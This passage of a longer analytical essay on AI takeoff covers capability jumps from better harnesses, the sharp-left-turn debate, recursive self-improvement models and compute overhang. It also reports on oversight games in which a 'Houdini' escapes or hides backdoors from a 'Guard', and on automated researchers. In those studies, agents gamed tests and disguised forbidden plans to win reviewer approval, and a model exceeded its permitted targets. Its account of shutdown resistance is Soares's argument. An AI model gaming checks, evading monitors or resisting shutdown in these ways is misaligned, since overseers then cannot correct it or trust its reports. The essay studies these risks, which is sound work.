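Capability can also jump without a new model, through elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model with tools, prompting or further training. The effect can be large. ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for Astra and, on the same day, 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The difference was in the harness, the software that shows the model each game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

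ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
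| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper at high effort, costing about $19,000 compared with $41,000 for the standard harness.

OpenAI had already found the cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

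This was a jump relative to inputs, because nobody added training compute or discovered a new algorithm. Users did not get a sudden gain, though, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, already used both settings. A developer that tested Sol's dangerous skills with the weaker software would have underestimated them and designed its safeguards for a less capable system than the one its customers had.

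DeepMind worries more about the opposite case, in which someone outside the company discovers a better technique that works on a model already in use. Users would then suddenly have abilities that no safety test had covered. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims such a result for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's testing. The higher figure comes from the software vendor itself and may not be comparable with ARC Prize's. If it is even roughly right, the best available estimate of Opus 5's ability on ARC-AGI-3's games was far too low for weeks after release, although the model had not changed.

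### The sharp left turn

Smooth growth in capability would not be enough if alignment failed to keep up. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far outside its training, and that the methods that kept it aligned will then stop working. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

He argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies success in all of them. A system that learns those lessons can therefore do well at tasks it has never met. No similar process brings its goals closer to the ones its developers intended, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. Accepting shutdown interferes with most goals, so in his view a system that reasons well enough will tend to find ways around its training to accept shutdown.

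Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to maximise their descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires and invented condoms. He imagines a similar failure in which a company trains its AI to let operators remove it from video games, finds this easy and concludes that alignment is simple, but the training fails once the AI is capable enough.

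Soares expects capability to increase suddenly, but much of his argument doesn't depend on this. If training stops working above a certain level of ability, it fails there whether a developer reaches that level in one step or in twenty. Small steps would help only if a system slightly above that level resisted its developers clumsily enough for them to notice and recover. Soares also says that none of this requires a system to redesign itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

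His view is hard to test in advance. He expects weaker systems to do increasingly well on tests of alignment, and thinks this will create a false sense of security. He concedes that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his theory. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a left turn, could change his mind, but he does not specify the levels.

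Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden jump in human capability had an unusual cause. Brains had improved gradually, but culture removed a bottleneck on passing knowledge between generations. For most of evolutionary history, almost everything an animal learned died with it, and only genes passed to the next generation. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as before.

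Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model, and each new model uses far more than the last, so reusing all the old computation would add little. He also rejects the comparison with human goals, because a modern person has a new brain that learned from different experiences, not an ancient brain moved to a new environment. In his view, ancient and modern people are like separate training runs, and differences between them are not evidence of how one trained system will behave in a new environment.

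Pope argues that alignment keeps up with capability. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically. A new design might require changes to a technique, but he thinks engineers could make them. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He worries more about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because he thinks data shapes a model's values much more than architecture does.

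This is a prediction, not an experimental result, although Pope urges researchers to test such pairs. Most of his eleven advances also made training cheaper or more stable, for example by using less memory, and none gave a model a new way of pursuing long tasks. OpenAI's research model of 2026 is a harder case, because its training in persistence and collaboration made the attack on Hugging Face possible. That is more interference than Pope's examples suggest, but it was not the failure Soares predicts, because the company could still shut the model down.

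In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objected to Pope's claim that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. He argued that if people could cite only cases with exactly the same mechanism, they would have to discard most historical comparisons. A commenter defended Pope, saying that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes. A commenter on Pope's essay wrote that there had been a second human leap, the rise of farming societies, which Pope's explanation does not cover. Pope has considerably weakened the analogy between evolution and AI, but his explanation of one leap cannot rule out a different cause for another.

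Commenters on the LessWrong version of the essay discussed whether AI capability could jump suddenly if a general system learned to teach itself without outside information, as a group of isolated mathematicians can with pens and paper. The game-playing system AlphaZero improved itself in a similar way and became superhuman within days. One commenter argued that if this worked reliably for a general system, capability might leap in every field. Another replied that early versions would probably be less efficient than ordinary training, so developers would adopt them gradually as they improved. The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 are a partial test, since they learn from their own attempts at solving problems. Their arrival roughly coincided with a doubling in the rate of progress on Epoch's index but no comparable leap in its level, which favours the second commenter's view so far.

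Much of the remaining disagreement is about supervision. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review that sets out the case on each side and ends up mostly pessimistic, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI learns on its own and how much people supervise it. On this view, an AI that people correct at every stage may well stay aligned as it improves, while one that learns by itself for months may not, even if both become equally capable.

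OpenAI reports one encouraging result from a model that improved sharply. It used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. A lesson from one generation thus seems to have carried over to a much stronger one. But a developer that knows about a failure can train against it and then score well on a test for it, and Soares expects such good results before the turn. The result is better evidence that OpenAI fixed a known problem than that Astra will behave well in situations the test does not cover.

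### What a jump does to the loop

Of the five premises, carry-over is likely to fail first. The developer's tests and safeguards suit the previous model's abilities and may be out of date by the time the new model finishes training. Some will still work, such as a rule that a person must approve every command. That rule does not depend on how capable the model is, at least until the model can mislead that person.

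If the new abilities include escaping control, survival is the next to fail, and survival matters most. In the toy model where risk grows with the square of the step, ten steps of 1 gave about a 90% chance of survival. If five of those ten units arrive in a single jump and the rest still come in steps of 1, the chance falls to 0.99⁵ × 0.75, or about 71%. A jump of all ten units is always fatal in this model, so even an 8% chance of one, a figure borrowed from the rough historical estimate, lowers the chance of survival from about 90% to about 83%.

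A sudden jump could make a new system's abilities and faults easier or harder to notice. Users quickly discover what a new model can do, and DeepMind values iterative deployment partly because users may find an ability that its staff missed. But they find it after release, and a much more capable system may be better at hiding a fault. Repair also takes longer when the developer has never seen a similar failure. However, a single jump does not shorten the time before the next generation, and the developer can delay it.

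A jump may even make people more likely to act on what they learn, which is the last premise, because a model that suddenly does something alarming gives them an obvious moment to stop. This helps only if the first two premises have held long enough for anyone to react.

### Wider safety margins

A developer that cannot rule out jumps can prepare for a stronger system than it expects, just as engineers build a bridge to carry more than its heaviest likely load. DeepMind gives the example of making test environments harder to escape before models can copy themselves out.

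A developer can get part of this margin cheaply by testing each model with the best tools and memory features it can find, and repeating the tests when someone discovers a better technique. ARC Prize's stronger harness cost less to run than its weaker one. Such testing would protect against many surprises from elicitation, though not against techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

A developer that allows for surprises in the next model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic estimates that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, so a developer would have needed safeguards good enough for a model four months ahead of schedule. That estimate comes from a broad index, and four months might be far too little for a single skill such as hacking or solving unfamiliar puzzles, where recent gains have been much more abrupt. The developer would have to pay for defences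 against abilities that may not arrive, and keep restrictions on models that may turn out not to need them.

DeepMind thinks a company can sometimes respond to an unexpected capability gain with an emergency effort, but that doing so repeatedly would be too expensive to sustain. It says that if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection against every possible gain would be economically infeasible. A developer that expected large jumps could not follow DeepMind's plan of preparing only for foreseeable improvements. It would have to limit each new model to a few closely watched users until it knew what the model could do, or stop training stronger models.

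## Acceleration when AI does AI research

Input continuity could still hold if AI systems took over a developer's research and did it ten times as fast as its staff, but a year's progress would then take about five weeks. People would have five weeks of use, instead of a year, to find faults, and the developer would have the same five weeks to correct them.

AI systems already do some AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. It warns that people might be more likely to lose control of systems that can build their own successors without help. How fast such systems could improve depends mainly on whether AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding more.

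### When growth runs away

DeepMind approaches this question with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, so the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate.
- I is research effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
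- λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Now suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power c. Research effort becomes c × A, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Putting this into the equation gives:

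dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Growth keeps accelerating if γ, or equivalently λ/β, is greater than 1. Each improvement then adds more to AI's research ability than it takes away by using up easy ideas. In the equation, A becomes infinite in finite time, though in reality chips, data or something else would run out first. If λ/β is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

Small differences in this ratio greatly change how long later doublings take. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. With a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes less than four months. With a ratio of 0.83, each takes 1.15 times as long, and the eleventh takes about four years.

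Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated the ratio from the history of several kinds of software. Their best data came from computer chess, where they found a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is little more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out runaway growth even in chess. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate was above 1, though not by a statistically significant amount.

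The model is crude. It overestimates growth by treating thinking as the only input to research, when researchers also need computing power for experiments. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, which leads it to underestimate growth. DeepMind concludes only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. To keep the capability gain between models the same, a developer that releases a model every quarter would have to release one every month if three years of progress took one year, and every nine days if ten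 years of progress did.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for signs that a runaway process had already begun. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model this happens if:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

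Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They used Epoch AI's data to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assumed that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as a gain in compute. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

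Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for that term, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that they were about four times as productive with Claude, which Cunningham and colleagues think was probably an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

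That 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the current figure is probably higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting twice as much benefit from an unreleased model as they had from Claude Mythos 5. If productivity rises 15% per point, it doubles in five points, so if these reports were accurate and the newer model was less than five points ahead, Anthropic would already have passed the threshold. Neither condition is safe to assume. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only part of what research requires, so doubling each researcher's output would not double the pace of research.

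Full automation would not guarantee runaway growth either, because AI may improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them nearly free. The total cost falls by half, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely to begin in abilities that are easy to check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once. Such uneven acceleration could badly hurt learning from deployment. Hacking could improve early along with programming, while the ability to judge whether a system has good intentions may lag because it is much harder to check.

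The pace of progress is also an unreliable warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The model implies that a developer can cross this threshold before anybody sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid below it. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore compatible with a ratio above or below 1.

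The distinction between runaway acceleration and a large one-off speedup may not matter much for learning from deployment. If a developer's research becomes ten times as fast and then stays at that speed, there is no intelligence explosion, but the developer still has only a tenth of the time to correct each model.

### The parts of a correction that stay slow

DeepMind's answer is to accelerate safety work too. If AI systems do much of the analysis and preparation, a capability gain that looks enormous for the time it took will look closer to normal relative to the amount of thought that went into preparing for it. Filan asked Albanie why DeepMind's plan, unlike some others, was not then mainly about automating safety research. Albanie replied that automation was implicit in the plan. The company is spreading its effort over several approaches for now, and would concentrate on automation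 if progress sped up.

AI can speed up the parts of a correction cycle that it is able to do. AI systems can read millions of transcripts, look for earlier examples of a failure, write new tests and propose changes to training. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, which its staff could not have done alone. Retraining can also go faster if the developer has enough computing power.

Other delays depend on events outside the company. A developer needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly. But if a fault appears in one of every thousand week-long tasks, the developer needs about 3,000 of those tasks, which take a week even if they all run at once. Faster AI might shorten the tasks, but not the parts that involve waiting for people. Deploying more widely shortens the wait for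 rare faults but exposes more people to them.

People also need time to discover problems, even when AI research speeds up. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend, but it would take them longer to notice that a chatbot was making students worse at writing. A company's managers also cannot easily speed up their own decisions about which behaviour is acceptable and whether an explanation is convincing. They could hand those decisions to an AI system, but they would first need to know that its judgement was sound.

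Even a modest fixed delay becomes important at high speed. Suppose that a correction cycle takes 12 weeks, of which three cannot be shortened, and that capability doubles every 17 weeks, close to the recent estimates of four months. If AI makes both research and the rest of the correction s times as fast:

correction cycle = 3 + 9/s weeks

doubling time = 17/s weeks

| Speed | Correction cycle | Doubling time | Growth during one cycle |
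|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12 weeks | 17 weeks | 1.6x |
| 2x | 7.5 weeks | 8.5 weeks | 1.8x |
| 5x | 4.8 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 2.7x |
| 10x | 3.9 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 4.9x |

When progress is ten times as fast, the developer corrects its models about three times as fast as before but is still further behind. Capability grows nearly fivefold between a failure and its fix, so the fix has to work across a much larger capability gap. Correcting many failures at once doesn't narrow this gap, because each fix still arrives 3.9 weeks after the failure.

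The result depends heavily on the length of the fixed delay. If AI could speed up the whole cycle, growth per cycle would stay at 1.6x however fast research went, which is the outcome DeepMind hopes for. If AI could speed up none of the cycle, growth per cycle would be about 130x. With one fixed week instead of three, it would be 2.4x. To know whether it can keep learning during an acceleration, a developer should therefore find out which parts of its cycle are waiting time and how long they last. In the example, AI labour can never bring the cycle below three weeks. To keep growth per cycle at 1.6x, the developer would have to limit research to about three times the old speed, even though ten times was possible.

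### Institutions are slower still

For legislatures, nearly all the delay is fixed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. If the length of task that AI could handle was doubling every seven months, it grew about fiftyfold over that period. Doubling every four months, it would grow about 900-fold in the same amount of time. AI could help officials draft a law or read consultation responses, but elected members still have to negotiate, and companies and courts need time to adjust.

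Legislators don't have to rewrite a law for every generation of models, because the law can require developers to test any model for certain dangers and to stop if they find them. This helps with the dangers legislators foresaw, but the social side of iterative deployment is supposed to help with unforeseen ones.

Cunningham and colleagues expect courts, regulators and democratic procedures to lag behind a rapid acceleration, and workers to suffer more if they have to change jobs quickly. They add that very fast change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Society would then be less able to correct mistakes when it most needed to.

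People can obstruct AI development faster than they can regulate it. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, and Cunningham and colleagues think political resistance could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. But people who object to a data centre in their town are responding to the building, so they may slow AI progress without learning anything about what is wrong with the models.

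### Letting each generation check the next

Delegating human judgement to AI systems that people already trust might reduce some of the delay it causes. Under this proposal, people establish that one generation is trustworthy and use it to supervise the next, slightly stronger one. If that works, the new generation supervises its successor, and so on until the systems are far more capable than any person. Albanie told Filan that using one aligned assistant to align its successor is difficult, and that progress might well have to stop because nobody could make a strong enough safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

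Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an early version of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor and trained a larger model on its answers, including the wrong ones. The larger model usually outperformed its supervisor. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 with the help of an additional training technique, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than its supervisor but well below its full ability. The experiment tested only whether a stronger model could overcome its supervisor's unintentional mistakes, and GPT-4 was not trying to deceive its supervisor.

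Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did make the stronger model an adversary. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that is trying to get away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the chance that the Guard wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

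A player 400 points behind in a game wins about one time in eleven. Each model also had a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each game, in each role, increased with general ability. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher:

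| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fell further when the AI being overseen, called the Houdini, was stronger. By comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US rules for nuclear reactors require the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

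These are games, and the two that resemble escapes are weak stand-ins for real escape attempts. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided who had won. In Backdoor Code, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and more capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their faults worked, not because the faults were harder to find. The differences between the games may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, so improving the supervisor helped. In Backdoor Code, the attacker benefited most from extra ability.

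### Why small gaps are not enough

Engels and colleagues' theory shows that dividing a large gap into small ones works only under certain conditions. Every handover has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each one. The table applies their formula to different numbers of handovers, assuming that the final system is 800 points above the first supervisor and that both roles benefit equally from general ability. The Guard's advantage is its lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability.

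| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One handover | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

If the Guard has no advantage, small capability gaps between it and the Houdini lower the overall chance of success. A Guard that faces a Houdini only slightly stronger than itself has a little less than an even chance, and winning eight such contests in a row is very unlikely. With an advantage of 800 points, four handovers raise the chance of success from 50% to 88%, but eight succeed slightly less often because each one adds another opportunity to fail. An intermediate step size is best, as in the toy model of releases with a fixed risk.

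A developer can give the supervisor an advantage by letting it read the new model's written reasoning, giving it more computing time, or restricting what the new model can do while the supervisor examines it. Because the size of this advantage matters so much, effort may be better spent on making it easier to supervise an equally capable model than on adding intermediate models.

Acceleration makes this harder because each handover has to fit between generations. If research speeds up tenfold and the developer keeps the capability gaps between generations the same size, it has a tenth of the time for each check. The supervising AI can work quickly, but people need time to examine the reasons for trusting it. If they skip that work, an error in one generation's supervision can pass into every later generation.

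### Automated alignment researchers

There is now some evidence that AI can speed up safety research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that, with little human help, retrains language models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave autonomous agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, and the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented that work as a test of whether AI can help alignment research as much as it helps the development of new models.

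The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and leaking private information, and assigned a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. The target models were small and had published weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

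Several rules were meant to prevent agents from scoring well without making a real improvement. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests. Chen and colleagues also hid one test per failure from the agents and rejected methods that significantly damaged the target's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their top methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that responds to an incident by adding a single new test may therefore end up with a fix that works only on that test.

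The agents' lead over people is smaller when only the best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six experienced researchers closed 20% on average, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison also favored the agents, whose best method was the winner of about 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' main advantages were the ability to keep trying and a lower cost. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, and on average they passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

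Another experiment is directly relevant to the plan for each generation to align the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. The early version had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

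This is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart, which is about seven weeks of progress at Epoch's trend of 14 points a year. If progress were ten times as fast, two points would take five days, and Sonnet 5's search would take half that time before anyone had checked the result. The experiment therefore supports supervision across small gaps at today's speed, but provides little evidence about larger ones. The 65% may also overstate how well the method works, because Sonnet 5 had been working to satisfy the same auditing tool that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers give models many of their new abilities.

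The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, flagged suspicious attempts, and a fuller review of those found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection; a later model might try harder.

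### What automated researchers cannot yet test

Chen and colleagues picked failures that people had already noticed and described, and that already had good tests. The agents speed up the repair stage of the correction cycle, but they help much less with noticing failures, which was the slowest part of several corrections in 2026. An automated researcher can't work on a failure that has no test because it is new or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to have written one.

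Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the histories of earlier generations to predict which failures the next one will have. They also suggest software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, which could greatly shorten the time between a user's complaint and a usable measurement. The predictive model would probably be least reliable when it was most needed, because it would then have to predict the faults of a system unlike those in its records.

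They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as AI takes over research on both. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some serious failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, so an agent studying them would wait days for each result. Capability research often gets results sooner, because it can quickly measure things like whether a program runs faster. The same amount of AI labour may therefore bring more progress in capability than in safety. If so, the table of correction cycles could be too optimistic, since it is based on the assumption that AI speeds up both equally apart from fixed delays.

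Another danger is that automated research will appear to succeed when it has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways that a plan for each agent to help align the next could fail. The first agent might sabotage the research. People and agents together might find no solution, in which case they would at least know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents had noticed. The paper argues that this last outcome is likely because alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. It sets sabotage aside to show that even honest agents could produce research that is convincing but wrong.

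The experiments so far don't answer this concern, since they used tasks where a test could show whether a method worked. The concern is also a problem for DeepMind's plan to halt when it cannot make a strong safety case. A developer with an undetected error in its research would have a safety case that looked strong, so it would not halt.

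## Unused computing power and the effect of pauses

A developer can take a very large step in capability even when research advances smoothly, because computing power can accumulate before anyone is able or allowed to use it. Compute overhang is computing power that is available but not yet used to train or run the strongest possible systems. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg warned in 2010 that if software were the last obstacle to human-level AI, there might be enough computers to run a great many copies by the time somebody wrote it. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014).

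A new training method can release an overhang of unused computing power. Suppose a company owns enough chips for a training run 20 times as large as its last one, but its current method stops producing gains beyond the old size. If a researcher finds a method that works at the larger size, the company can use 20 times as much computing power in its next run without buying more chips. It could also use the chips to run more AI systems that do research. Lifting a ban on large training runs has the same effect if factories kept making chips during the ban.

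A pause creates an overhang only to the extent that companies keep adding and improving chips while it lasts. The hours that chips stand idle don't add to the overhang, because a data centre that is switched off for six weeks can't do twelve weeks' work in the next six.

### Altman's case for an early start

In a 2023 footnote to OpenAI's plan for AGI, Altman used compute overhang to make the case for building AGI sooner. He wrote that many at the company thought "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" would be safest, meaning that AGI would arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that an early start would lead to slower progress afterwards because developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang.

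Outside writers who did not fully accept the argument have tried to reconstruct its strongest version. In 2023 the few companies at the frontier were all Western, and most took AI risk seriously. Later there might be more companies, in rival countries, with less interest in safety. Chips would also be cheaper and more plentiful, so a breakthrough could lead to a larger jump in capabilities. Extra time is also more useful once powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and legislators usually respond to things they have already seen.

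The argument favors reaching AGI early only if waiting makes sudden progress more likely, and only if the time gained later is worth more than the time given up now. If progress would be equally slow either way, a late start would be safer, since people would have the same time during the transition and extra years before it. Suppose that hurrying gives up six months now and gains three months later, when systems are powerful but still correctable. For hurrying to be worthwhile, a month at that later stage would have to be worth more than two months today.

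Companies also have more control over when they start than over how fast progress is afterwards. A developer could hurry towards AGI, as the argument recommends, and then find that progress is rapid for reasons unrelated to spare chips, such as automated research. The argument favours using existing chips early, but it also counts against ordering more chips than developers can use in small steps. Altman did not rely on an early start alone. In the same document, OpenAI said it might become important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

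### Whether progress rebounds after a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) cited compute overhang as a reason not to halt AI research. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden progress. If progress is slow, "each new AI system is only modestly more powerful than the last", and developers can use well-tested systems to help align the next one. Belrose feared that a pause would destroy this advantage.

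Belrose argued that governments would find it much harder to halt chip development than AI training, because so many industries use the same chips. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Existing models would improve during the pause, since cheaper chips would let them generate and check more ideas before answering. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train much larger models.

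Belrose also thought a pause would damage alignment research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thought their theoretical work did very little to show how to align one. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers limited to today's models could still study agents that cheat, collude and break out of test environments, things GPT-4 was too weak to do.

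The main evidence against a rebound comes from AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which looked for one in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A clear case would show steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend as the technology used better inputs. The study found only one partial match, the land speed record. The record stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. The LessWrong discussion of the study added the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the navies of the other great powers showed no such pattern.

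AI Impacts suggested several reasons why rebounds are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year.
- Investors leave a field that may remain illegal, and skilled people follow them.
- A ban reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs. AI developers are among the largest buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones, so chip makers would probably invest less during a pause.

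The last point applies to AI but not to the land speed record, because racing drivers bought almost none of the world's jet engines. Funding might also be slow to recover. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* thought that existing computers could keep today's AI running through a pause, but doubted that the companies and financial arrangements behind it would survive.

History may still be a poor guide to AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, so cheaper inputs do not help much once a pause ends. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The study concluded that an overhang was plausible but should not be the default expectation.

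Which side is right probably depends on how long the pause lasts. During a pause of a few months, chip factories would keep filling existing orders, but little unused computing power could accumulate. A great deal could in principle accumulate during a twenty-year ban, but investors would have little reason to pay for it. The most dangerous case is a pause of a year or two with a known end date, since companies would have the time and the incentive to build data centres for the day it ended.

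### Using the backlog in stages

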